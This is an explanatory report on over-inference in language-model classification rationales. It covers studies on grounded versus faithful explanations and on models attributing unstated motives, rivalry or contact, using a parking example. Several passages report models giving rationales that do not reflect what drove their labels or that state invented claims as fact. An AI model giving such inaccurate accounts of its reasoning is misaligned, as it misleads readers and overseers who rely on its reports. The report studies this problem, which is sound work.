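# Over-inference in language-model rationales: when stated reasons add claims the text does not support

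## Rationales and the claims a text supports

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, film reviews can be sorted into positive and negative, or news reports by whether they describe forced labour. A large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues, can do this from written instructions alone and can also write out reasons for its choice. The chosen category is called the label, and the written reasons are called the rationale. Over-inference occurs when a rationale makes a claim that the text neither states nor reasonably implies, often about a motive or a quarrel.

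Take an invented text of two sentences: "New people moved in next door. The street is full of cars now." Someone asks a model whether the text describes conflict, cooperation or neither. The model outputs "conflict", with a rationale that makes six claims:

1. New neighbours arrived.
2. The street is full of cars.
3. Some of the cars are theirs.
4. They take the spaces on purpose.
5. The households compete for scarce parking.
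6. They have argued about it.

The text states the first two claims outright. A reader can plausibly infer in one step that some of the cars belong to the newcomers, since people who move house tend to bring their cars, and the word "now" links the full street to the arrival. The text does not support the rest, because it mentions no one's purpose, no shortage of parking (every house on a full street may have its own driveway), and no conversation between the households. Yet purpose, competition and argument make "conflict" look like the right label, and without them the rationale describes only a street with more cars on it than before.

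It's reasonable to guess that whoever wrote those two sentences was annoyed. But the guess appears in the rationale in the same declarative form as the facts, so someone who reads only the rationale can't tell which is which.

Each item on the list is an atomic claim, the smallest statement that a person can check on its own. Half of the rationale is fine, so a single verdict on the whole would be hard to give. Automatic scoring also starts by splitting a rationale into atomic claims.

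### Label first or reasons first

The prompt given to a model usually contains the text, the possible labels and some definitions. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) had models classify internet memes. Their prompt defines a figure of speech such as metaphor, then asks for a "Yes" or "No" label followed by an explanation that refers to the relevant parts of the meme. A prompt in *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) asks the model to pick the label, copy one to three short passages from the text word for word, and then write a brief explanation. A simple string comparison can verify the copied passages, but nothing comparable constrains the explanation.

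The order of label and rationale matters because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built small neural networks for both orders in *e-SNLI*. Ye and Durrett (2022) call the two orders "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict" in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*.

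In predict-then-explain, the model writes the label before the rationale, so the rationale can't change the label, though worked examples with explanations in the prompt can still affect it. In explain-then-predict, the rationale comes first and becomes part of the input from which the model produces the label. Chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, follows this order. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, observed that models tend to give their labels more confidently when an explanation comes first.

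In the parking example, if the label comes first, "they have argued about it" justifies a choice the model has already made. If the rationale comes first, the invented argument is already in the context when the model picks a label, which makes "conflict" hard to avoid. Many current models combine the two orders by writing a long chain-of-thought, then a label, then a short explanation for the user, which is again a rationale after the fact.

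### Entailment, contradiction and the neutral case

Researchers had a vocabulary for the relation between a text and a claim long before models wrote rationales. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one passage, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard three-way split. Write *T* for the text and *c* for the claim:

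- Entailment: *c* follows from *T*.
- Contradiction: not-*c* follows from *T*.
- Neutral: neither follows.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 such pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the definitely true caption was "There are animals outdoors", the one that might be true was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the definitely false one had the pets sitting on a couch.

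Like an over-inferring rationale, that last caption fits the scene but adds a purpose (and makes the dogs young). The only difference is that the worker offered it as a possibility. Hypotheses can add relationships in the same way. In one pair that Ye and Durrett reproduce, a woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler, and the hypothesis calls her the child's grandmother. The human explanation for the neutral label is that she may not be the grandmother.

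Under this scheme, the text entails that new neighbours arrived and that the street is full of cars. A rationale that called the street empty would contradict the text, and a reader could show the mistake by pointing to a sentence. Over-inferred claims are neutral, meaning that the text neither entails nor contradicts them. The claim that some of the cars belong to the new neighbours is also strictly neutral, because they might not own a car, but it is a reasonable implication. Over-inference therefore includes only neutral claims that the text does not reasonably imply. People disagree about how broadly to define a reasonable implication.

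People find it hard to judge when a text neither supports nor contradicts a claim, even when labelling is their only task. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements each for about 57,000 pairs and measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in a costume and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Some of this disagreement is no doubt carelessness, but some comes from the instructions, which told workers to use both the caption and their knowledge of the world, which differs from person to person.

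### Grounded, faithful, plausible

A rationale is grounded if the text supports its claims. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's label, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the now usual distinction between faithful and plausible in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and criticized researchers for often conflating the two.

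Suppose experiments show that the parking model outputs "conflict" for any text that contains the words "next door". Here are three rationales the model might write.

| Rationale | Grounded? | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The street is full of cars." | Yes | No, the cars played no part | Hardly, as a reason for "conflict" |
| "People who live next door to each other are in conflict." | No | Yes, this association produced the label | No |
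| "The neighbours have fallen out over parking." | No | No | Yes |

Checking groundedness requires only the rationale and the text, but checking plausibility also requires readers, and the result depends on who they are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the invented content.

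Faithfulness is the hard one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can't assess it at all, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and recommend measuring degrees. The evidence has to come from experiments on the model. Siegel and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into the text and record two things: whether the label changes (*I* = 1 if it does, otherwise 0) and whether the rationale mentions the new word (*M* = 1 if it does). Their score is the correlation between the two,

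φ = corr(*M*, *I*),

which is high when rationales mention the words that matter and leave out those that don't. An earlier test looked only at insertions that changed the label, and a model could get a perfect score on it by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Such a rationale would be perfectly grounded and would reveal nothing about what drove the label.

Across 62 models, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on faithfulness. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and advised against trusting self-explanations in general. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a convincing rationale is evidence only that a model can write rationales.

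Better faithfulness would not prevent over-inference, though. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation. If something in the parking model's processing did amount to assuming that the households had argued, then "they have argued about it" is a faithful report of an assumption the text does not support. That report would be useful to the model's developer, but it would still misinform a reader who wants to know what happened on the street.

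The word "faithful" can mislead, because many researchers use it for what this report calls "grounded". Zhou and colleagues had raters score the "faithfulness" of meme explanations by judging whether the meme's image or text supported every part of the explanation. Madsen and colleagues use "interpretability-faithfulness" for the other sense, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

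Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, had four open models classify film reviews by sentiment and news articles by signs of forced labour. When a model got the label right, they asked it to pick out the words that supported the label, then compared its choice with the words human annotators had marked. On English reviews, agreement between model and human choices, measured by kappa, was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for the fourth. On the articles, it varied by the sign of forced labour, from 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability and from 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence. Words chosen by a standard technique that traces the label back through the network barely agreed with the human choices.

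Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the chosen words and measuring how far the probability of the correct label fell. The models' own choices did about as well as those of the tracing technique. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) used other datasets and tracing techniques, and found that the words models picked when prompted were less faithful than those picked by tracing. They kept the misclassified texts in their analysis, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

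Both studies are limited as evidence on over-inference because their rationales are lists of words taken from the input, and such a list can't contain a claim such as "somebody argued". Brandl and Eberle call free-text explanations the more realistic case. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025) examines free-text explanations from models that had to tell machine-written from human-written passages. Human annotators often found invented content in the explanations, even when the label was correct. It was more common when the label was wrong, and in those cases the models cited features that the passage did not have.

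### An early measurement, and other names

Ye and Durrett showed early on that rationales can be unsupported by their input. They tested four language models on two question-answering datasets and one inference dataset, and scored explanations for factuality (whether the explanation is grounded in the input) and consistency (whether it entails the model's answer).

Ye and Durrett's cleanest test uses artificial contexts of eight short sentences, such as "Christopher agrees with Kevin" and "Kevin is a student", with questions like "Who hangs out with a student?" An explanation counts as factual only if both of its parts appear verbatim in the context. With predict-then-explain, InstructGPT's explanations were consistent 95.2% of the time and factual 51.6% of the time. With explain-then-predict, they were consistent 64.8% of the time and factual 72.8% of the time. The strongest model tested,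 text-davinci-002, reached 91.6% factuality when it explained first and 83.2% when it explained afterwards. But when Ye and Durrett reversed the two sentences inside each explanation, text-davinci-002 did better explaining afterwards, by 86.0% to 79.6%.

These models are from 2022, and their rates are a poor guide to current models. The more interesting finding is that an explanation can fit the answer but not the text. The parking rationale follows this pattern, since its unsupported claims are the ones that make it fit the answer "conflict". Ungrounded explanations also helped identify wrong answers. Ye and Durrett raised InstructGPT's accuracy on the artificial task from 52.4% to 74.8% by rejecting answers whose explanations failed the check and moving to the model's next candidate.

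Most of their failures, however, are misreadings rather than over-inference in the narrow sense. In a typical one, Jonathan is a tailor in the context but a typist in the explanation, an error a reader can catch by checking one sentence of the context. The study did not score factuality on the inference dataset, where explanations rely on common sense, because such statements could not easily be grounded in the input or judged true or false. It therefore does not measure the neutral case.

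Later work, mostly on related tasks, has given the problem several names. Zhou and colleagues use "over-interpretation" for cases where a model relies on an exaggerated aspect of a meme to justify a positive label. One model labeled a motivational picture of a determined baby sarcastic and gave the reason that real planning is chaotic. In *Mind the Motions* (2025), a study of body language, the same word means finding psychological meaning in a gesture where human annotators found none. This is more an error in the answer than in the reasons for it.

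The closest match to over-inference is "epistemic overreach", a term that *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies to explanations that imply more than the evidence can justify, even if none of their claims is obviously false. In that study, models explained unusual days in students' phone and sleep data.

"Rationale hallucination" is a broader term. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it in image-and-text moderation both for visual details that the image doesn't support and for wrong explanations of why the content is harmful or harmless. The paper also shows that a model's labels can become more accurate while its rationales become less well supported. On one set of memes, an elaborate prompting method raised a model's accuracy from 66.4% to 72.0%, but the average share of visual facts in its rationales that the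 image supported fell from 73.3% to 63.9%.

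## What models add: intent, competition for resources and personal interaction

The unsupported half of the parking rationale contains three kinds of claim: intent ("They take the spaces on purpose"), competition for resources ("the households compete for scarce parking") and personal interaction ("they have argued about it"). A text can support any one of these without the others. For example, people can compete for a parking space without ever speaking.

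| Claim | What the text must contain | A sentence that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A stated aim, or an act with no other likely purpose | "He told the postman he parks there to keep us out." |
| Competition | A resource, two parties who want it, and a gain for one that limits the other | "There are six spaces, and our two households have nine cars to park every night." |
| Personal interaction | Contact between the parties | "I went round to complain and she shut the door on me." |

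Literature searches found no study in which annotators read classifiers' rationales and sorted the unsupported claims into intent, competition for resources and personal interaction. Research on intent comes closest, but in most of it models rate motives, interpret remarks or advise people rather than explain a label. The evidence on competition and personal interaction is indirect, and consists mainly of definitions that researchers wrote for other purposes and of errors that resemble such claims.

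### Intent and motive

If a text says that someone squeezed glue into a neighbour's lock, a reader can infer intent even if the text doesn't state it, because the act has hardly any other use. Leaving a car on a public street has an ordinary purpose, so the parking text would need evidence of intent, such as a remark by one of the newcomers, before a rationale could call the parking deliberate obstruction.

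*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) treats the attribution of intent as natural language inference, where the test is whether the premises entail a hypothesis about what someone intends. Read strictly, almost no description of behaviour passes this test, since even the glue could be a botched repair. The standard "an act with no other likely purpose" is therefore looser than entailment, requiring only that the text reasonably imply the intent.

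"On purpose" also combines several judgments that a careful annotator would separate. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), annotators assign a person in a story separate values for intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation. The new neighbours presumably park voluntarily, may know that the street fills up, and could perhaps park somewhere else. All of this could be true even if they have never thought about the household next door, so a rationale that moves from "they knew" to "they meant to" has added the intention itself.

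Models can agree with people about whether someone acted well but disagree about that person's motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups of people (125 and 742 participants). All of them rated the moral character of a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They also rated four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and a "competitive" motive, which here means wanting to harm a colleague, not competing for scarce resources.

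The models' average ratings of character across the four versions of the story correlated with those of the smaller human group at 0.90 to 0.95, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages. Their ratings of motives differed from people's. People rated the wish to help about the same whether the physician reported the fraud or stayed silent (a difference of 0.01 points on a six-point scale), while the models rated it 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when the physician reported. People also rated hostility 0.66 points higher when the physician reported, while the change in the models' ratings ranged from −0.38 to +0.49. Across all conditions, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm 1.07 points lower.

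This comparison suggests that agreement on verdicts is poor evidence of agreement about motives. Someone who checked only whether a classifier's labels matched human labels would not notice that it attributed more kindness to whistleblowers than people did. The comparison doesn't measure over-inference, because every respondent had to rate every motive, the people were guessing too, and it used ratings instead of written rationales.

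In other settings, models add hostility. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested whether models understand what people imply when they ask a question. They kept the wording of each question fixed, varied the situation, and offered five possible meanings. In one item, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries and an older one "confidently" offers to carry some. Human annotators read this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren call the error "malintent attribution" and suggest that the models inferred condescension from the confident manner. They found that people are reluctant to assume bad intentions without an explicit cue.

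The same study includes a related error without hostility. A parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People interpreted this as a request to lower the volume, while a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. An apology is compatible with the scene but requires assumptions that listeners don't normally make, so it falls in the neutral category, where over-inference occurs.

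On 67% of 400 difficult items, the best model chose the meaning that most annotators had agreed on, while individual annotators averaged 88%. Arai and Ren picked these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. Requiring a written justification before the answer changed accuracy by three percentage points or less for eleven of the twelve models. The study is limited evidence about rationales, because the hostile reading was already on the list and the model only had to pick it.

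Models don't consistently lean towards hostile or kind motives, and the direction may depend partly on whom the claim is about. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentalLoom, a set of 604 short first-person accounts of ambiguous encounters. In one, the narrator shares some news, and a friend called Sarah says flatly that it is something to be proud of, then turns back to her drink. Language models wrote the accounts under a rule to describe only observable behaviour. For example, an account can say that a person carried on with an activity without replying, but not that the person "ignored" the narrator.

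Eight models then explained the other person's behaviour over four turns, without receiving any new facts about the encounter. Another language model graded the explanations, and its grades agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample (kappa 0.82). In the first turn, 30.5% of the explanations were negative and 17.6% were positive. When the grader considered only what an explanation implied about the other person's attitude to the narrator, 9.7% were negative and 18.2% were positive. The models suggested fairly often that someone like Sarah was upset, but less often that she disliked the person asking.

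When the user began by describing symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations rose from 30.5% to 38.9%, although the user's low mood is at best weak evidence about what the friend was thinking.

Fong and colleagues also tracked how firmly the models committed themselves. These are the average shares of explanations at each level of certainty when the user disclosed no symptoms:

| Certainty of the explanation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
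|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 93.6% | 53.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |
| Likely or preferred | 1.6% | 44.6% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| High certainty | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Fong and colleagues conclude that commitment can strengthen under repeated questioning even when the evidence stays the same. This is supported mainly by a large increase in explanations that a model presented as likely or preferred. The average share of high-certainty explanations was practically the same at the end as at the beginning, although it rose from 2.5% to 18.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7.2% to 14.4% for Nemotron-3-Super, and fell for the other six models.

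Part of that change must come from the wording of the requests. The first was for a list of as many plausible explanations as possible, and the later ones were for the model's own view. But when Fong and colleagues gave the models only the final request, the answers were less certain than after the full dialogue. The repetition therefore seems to have had some effect of its own.

The wording effect may matter more for rationales. A classification prompt resembles the later turns because the model must give one label and the reasons for it, rather than list everything that might be going on. A model that would have listed "they may be doing it on purpose" as one of ten possibilities must either include it in its only explanation or leave it out.

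Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, studied single replies to people who wanted help with an ambiguous situation, such as a supervisor who had turned cold in two meetings. They gave 24 prompts to three models and judged that only 9 of the 72 replies preserved the uncertainty. Their criterion was strict. A reply failed if it recommended any action that assumed a particular reading, and 63 did. Settling on one account of what had happened or what the other person meant is closer to what happens in a rationale, and 29 replies (40%) did this. In one case, the user's date had laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting, and Gemini's reply described "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again".

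Of the 72 replies, 63 used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still favoured a single interpretation. This suggests that adding "perhaps" to "they take the spaces on purpose" would not help much if the rest of the rationale still treated the purpose as the reason for the label. One author did all the coding, and the replies date from March 2025, so the percentages are a rough guide.

Claims about people's inner lives include more than motives. In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to infer how members of an online community would respond to a story. Its inferences included what members would think the author wanted, how they would explain an event and what they would expect to happen next. Survey participants judged at least 94% of the inferences plausible. Mire and colleagues examined the 100 lowest-rated inferences to see what had gone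 wrong.

Some of these inferences exaggerated feelings. When a commenter analysed a footballer's failed play, the model inferred that many readers would feel frustrated. Others exaggerated consequences. When someone mentioned owning video games they had never played, the model inferred that the conversation would get them to start. The model also added lessons that the author hadn't drawn. When one person described losing feeling in their fingers, which interfered with guitar practice, the model inferred a lesson about community support relieving isolation, though nothing in the story suggested that anyone was isolated.

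In the remaining faults, the model treated readers as agreeing when they were divided, for example over a town's response to someone who had drilled drainage holes in a park slide. It overlooked earlier conversation, and so described an older parent's errand as peaceful when the thread was about people with dementia who keep driving. It also misjudged the point of a story, presenting a complaint about a taxi ride as a lesson on professionalism. Many of the 100 inferences had no obvious fault, which Mire and colleagues attributed to the subjectivity of plausibility ratings.

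This model was told to go beyond the text, so its mistakes show which additions people reject, not how often a classifier would make them unprompted. An error from an earlier step of the same project is closer to the parking case. GPT-4o had to summarise posts, and it sometimes invented details when a post was extremely short. It summarised "Just a heads up for fans of the show" as an announcement that a show was airing at a new time in the UK. The prompt had forbidden the model to reply that the text was too short to summarise, and Mire and colleagues suspect that this made the problem worse. A classifier that must always give reasons for its label is in a similar position when it receives two sentences about parked cars.

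### Competition for resources

A claim of competition has more parts than a claim of intent, and a text may support some of them and not others. In one MentalLoom account, Mark tells the manager on a team call that he finished the client report, which the narrator had earlier sent him as a draft. Credit for the report is plausibly a resource, and if the manager gives all of it to Mark, there is less for the narrator. But Mark may have finished the report from that draft, and the account doesn't establish whether the narrator wanted recognition or whether Mark meant to deny it. The account supports the statement that Mark and the narrator both worked on the report, but it would need at least one more sentence to support the claim that they are competing for credit.

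*'The Enemy Among Us'* (Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues, 2018) detects hate speech using intergroup threat theory, which comes from social psychology and explains prejudice by perceived threats. The theory distinguishes realistic threats, which include competition for scarce resources such as jobs, houses, benefits and healthcare, from symbolic threats, which come from differences in values, norms and beliefs. A post that complains about newcomers taking all the council houses expresses a realistic threat. If a post complains about their customs, the threat is symbolic, and a rationale that explained it by competition for resources would add a claim the post doesn't support.

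The word "perceived" is important here because people can believe that another group is taking their jobs when it isn't. Such a post supports, at most, the claim that its writer sees a competition. A rationale that leaves out "the writer believes" presents that opinion as a fact about the two groups.

Theories of this kind also make it easy to read competition for resources into a text that doesn't mention any. Alorainy and colleagues describe "get them out" as an act of speech intended to protect resources for the speaker's own group. This may well be correct as a generalisation about hostile language, but it would be over-inference as a rationale for a post containing only those three words, because they name no resource and the writer's complaint could just as well be about religion. Human researchers can read a theory into a text too, and a codebook that defines conflict in terms of resources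 gives a model a ready-made claim to add.

According to Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, the stereotype content model, another theory from social psychology, holds that people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. Cooperativeness is only one part of warmth, which also includes whether others seem benevolent and inclined towards friendly contact. Competence is about whether they seem able to act on their intentions. Ayesh and colleagues split warmth into trust and sociability and had people rate 1,633 pairs, each made up of a sentence and the person or group it was about.

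Low warmth is not evidence of competition. One post in their collection asks everybody who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue for the grown-ups. It portrays religious people as very unsociable (−3, the lowest possible score), but it describes nothing in short supply. The rating scale is also awkward to use for detecting over-inference, because a score of 0 can mean that the sentence is neutral about the target, that the question doesn't apply, or that the sentence contains no relevant information. An annotator who checks a rationale has to distinguish these meanings, because "the text describes a neutral relationship" is itself a claim that needs support.

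The most concrete definition comes from work on video. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTS-Bench*, had models watch short clips and score how each person sees the relationship with the other, on six scales. One scale runs from cooperative to competitive, and each of its levels comes with behaviour to look for:

| Score | Stance | Behaviour to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Highly cooperative | Sharing all findings and resources | A doubles tennis pair |
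| +1 | Cooperative | Offering advice and helpful information | Colleagues on a project |
| 0 | Neutral or mixed | Sharing little, working at one's own pace | Two strangers working in the same place |
| −1 | Competitive | Holding back key tips, comparing results out loud | Salespeople on the same team |
| −2 | Highly competitive | Withholding information strategically | Lawyers in a trial |

At the bottom of the scale, one person can achieve their goal only if the other doesn't, which matches the third part of the condition for competition. Scoring each direction separately is also useful, since one person may see a rivalry that the other doesn't.

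By these criteria, the parking text rates a 0. Nobody in it withholds, guards or compares anything, and the two households are about as competitive as strangers who work in the same building. The scale would be less useful if annotators relied on its other column of signs, which Zhang and colleagues call "psychological observables". For −2, these include a zero-sum mindset. Annotators can't observe a mindset, so if they used it as evidence of competition, they would be supporting one inference with another.

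The stance scale was hard for the models. On clips from an existing collection, GPT-5 matched the reference labels 61.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.9%, where guessing would give 20%. Three open models matched them between 10.5% and 31.5% of the time. GPT-5's lead is hard to interpret because GPT-5 also wrote the first draft of the labels, and the human annotators changed only about a quarter of its scores. Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors, since a model that overestimated rivalry could be as accurate as one that overestimated teamwork.

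### Personal interaction

Whether two parties have had contact is usually the easiest of these questions to settle, because one of them must have spoken to, written to, touched or otherwise dealt with the other. The writer of the parking text mentions the new neighbours, but a mention does not show that they have had any contact.

When Fong and colleagues built MentalLoom, they required every account to involve the narrator directly. The other person must address the narrator, respond to them, act toward them or exclude them, and a narrator who only watches or overhears other people does not qualify. An annotator of rationales could adopt this rule unchanged except for exclusion, which includes not being invited. One person can exclude another without the two meeting, so a rationale that described such an exclusion as a conversation would add a claim the text does not support.

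Claims about interaction also need different amounts of evidence. "They have argued" needs more than "they have spoken", and "they have been on bad terms for months" needs more still. If the text said that the writer had asked the newcomers to move a van, it would show that they had been in contact, but not that they had argued, because the newcomers may have apologised and moved it.

Figures of speech are a likely source of error. One of the posts that Ayesh and colleagues collected describes Hillary Clinton as someone who "lies to your face". Taken literally, the phrase implies that Clinton and the reader meet in person. In pilot runs, Ayesh and colleagues noticed that models took sarcastic and ironic posts at face value, so they added definitions of sarcasm, irony and hyperbole to their prompts. They don't describe a model inventing a meeting from a figure of speech, but that would be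 the same mistake. Tags on social media are another borderline case. Tagging a politician in a post may send that person a notification, but it doesn't show that the politician replied or that the two know each other.

The nearest evidence on how models handle personal interaction comes from cases where the interaction did take place. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) is about mental-health inference, in which models had to answer questionnaire items about young people from their social media conversations. The critical errors came when a model took observable communication as evidence of a feeling or judgement that the conversation did not establish. For example, frequent or affectionate messages do not rule out loneliness.

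Invented contact is harder to study with the existing datasets because most of them guarantee that contact took place. In every MentalLoom account, the other person does something to the narrator, and Zhang and colleagues kept only videos in which several speakers are visible and audible. Models can therefore misjudge the contact in these datasets but not invent it. A proper test would need texts about people the writers have probably never met. The collection by Ayesh and colleagues would suit this well, since about 70% of its sentence-target pairs concern Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or Barack Obama, but they asked the models only for ratings, not reasons.

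## Where reasonable inference ends

Readers have to add something to the parking text to understand it. They must infer whom "next door" refers to, presumably the writer, and "now" suggests that the street used to have fewer cars. A rule against every addition would therefore forbid ordinary reading as well as the invented argument. The hard part is deciding which additions a rationale may present as part of what the text conveys.

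### How a text conveys more than its words

In linguistics, an implicature is one of several kinds of meaning that a speaker can convey without literally stating them. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gives the example of someone who answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do", which normally amounts to a refusal. The speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, for instance by adding "but I'll come anyway".

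A presupposition is something that must already be true for a sentence to make sense. "Dan has stopped parking on the pavement" presupposes that Dan used to park there, and so does "Dan hasn't stopped parking on the pavement". Common-sense inference draws on knowledge of the world as well as of language. If somebody left ice cream in a hot car all afternoon, it melted, whether or not the speaker meant to convey that.

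A rough test for a claim in a rationale is to add a sentence to the text that cancels the claim and see whether it reads naturally. Suppose the parking text continued with "We haven't met them yet." That would be a natural next sentence, so the first two sentences can't have conveyed that the households had argued. If the text instead continued with "None of the cars are theirs", readers would wonder why the writer had mentioned the newcomers at all. That sentence wouldn't contradict the text, but it would cancel an inference that readers had good reason to make.

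### A strict standard and a pragmatic one

Under a strict standard, a rationale may contain only claims that the text entails. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, worked out a precise version for summaries of documents. Write *D* for the document, *s* for a sentence in the summary, *E* for knowledge of the outside world and ⊨ for "entails". Leaving aside ambiguous sentences and those without factual content, there are four possibilities:

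- Supported: *D* ⊨ *s*.
- Contradicting: *D* ⊨ not-*s*.
- Out-Dependent: *D* alone does not entail *s*, but *D* and *E* together do.
- Fabricated: *D* does not contradict *s*, but even *D* and *E* together do not entail it.

In one article, the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket in 1986, which is summarized as six wins at the Masters Tournament. Golf fans will think this is practically stated in the article, but other readers have to look up what the jacket means, so the summary sentence is Out-Dependent. Of 2,044 summary sentences from various models, about 9% were Out-Dependent and 12% were Fabricated.

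The best argument for the strict standard is that the verdict depends less on who is checking. Ding and colleagues criticise an established guideline for relying on an idealised "generic hearer", because real annotators differ in culture and expertise. In their own scheme, an annotator must cite a reliable source for the missing fact before labelling a sentence Out-Dependent. But the scheme treats knowledge of the language, including how people normally use it, as part of the document, so a refusal by implicature could still count as supported.

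Under a pragmatic standard, a rationale may contain whatever a competent reader would take the writer to mean. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari et al., 2025) defends something close to this. In one of its examples, Kim reads some peer reviews and then "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake". Readers learn that Kim disliked the reviews and ate an unusual amount of cheesecake, although the sentence states neither. Someone who refused to draw these conclusions would have misunderstood it. Likewise, when Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies "I am too tired", a reader who records only that Sophie is tired has missed that she is declining the invitation.

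Havaldar and colleagues call such a claim an implied entailment. The text must make the claim definitely correct, but seeing this takes an extra step, such as applying world knowledge or interpreting a figure of speech. They built a dataset of 40,000 claims about 10,000 short texts, with each claim labelled explicit, implied, neutral or contradictory. On a sample of 200 claims, annotators agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71), and the majority matched the intended label 93.5% of the time. But the annotators were the six authors, who had practised on 16 examples and compared their answers, so this is probably close to the best achievable agreement.

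Some examples from Havaldar and colleagues show how much the pragmatic standard can allow. In one, Jeanette "reluctantly" complains to the homeowners association after many attempts to resolve a noise problem with a neighbour. Havaldar and colleagues treat it as implied that she feels bad neighbours should be held accountable. She may feel that way, but she may also just want to sleep. Unlike the parking text, this one does describe a dispute, but inferring a principle from an action is the kind of inference that produces invented motives.

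Another question is whose reading counts as competent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that entailment labels in language research record what typical annotators perceive. It calls this "entailment by democracy" and argues that it gives no basis for judging whether an inference is correct. If most annotators assumed that newcomers who fill a street with cars are being inconsiderate, that prejudice would count as a reasonable implication under a majority vote.

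A rule from fact-checking falls between the two standards. The annotation instructions for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, allow only basic facts that an average English speaker is likely to know, such as "Canada is a country" but not Canada's rank by land mass. If annotators are unsure whether something is common sense, they must assume it isn't.

### The third parking claim

The two standards classify "Some of the cars are theirs" differently. The text doesn't entail this, and world knowledge doesn't establish it either, because no source an annotator could cite would prove that these particular people brought a car. Under Ding and colleagues' definitions, the claim is therefore Fabricated, the same class as "They have argued about it", which seems too harsh. The middle category covers facts that someone can look up, such as what a green jacket means, but not inferences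 that are merely likely.

The claim probably passes under the pragmatic standard, since "now" ties the cars to the arrival. Someone who insisted on "definitely correct" might still call it neutral. The claims about purpose, competition and argument fail under both standards, because the text would not be misleading if the households were on excellent terms.

Which standard to use depends mainly on what the label is about. Sarcasm, refusals and veiled insults depend on what the writer means, so a strict standard would exclude what the model is supposed to detect. A strict standard with something like the *AVeriTeC* allowance is safer for labels about what happened between people, such as forced labour in a news report, because a wrong addition becomes a false statement about somebody. Medical and legal texts call for similar care. Havaldar and colleagues warn that their data may generalise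 poorly to such texts, and that readers from different cultures may disagree about what a text implies.

The parking question is about events, so a cautious rationale would say that the newcomers *probably* brought some of the cars, but leaving out "probably" would not count as over-inference.

### Why explanations need to add something

An explanation that adds nothing can be useless. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examines rationales people wrote for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question asks what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The answer is "full of air", and the rationale is that air can't stay in an object with a hole in it. By contrast, the whole rationale for a question about where to find a cheap book is "discount shop retail shop".

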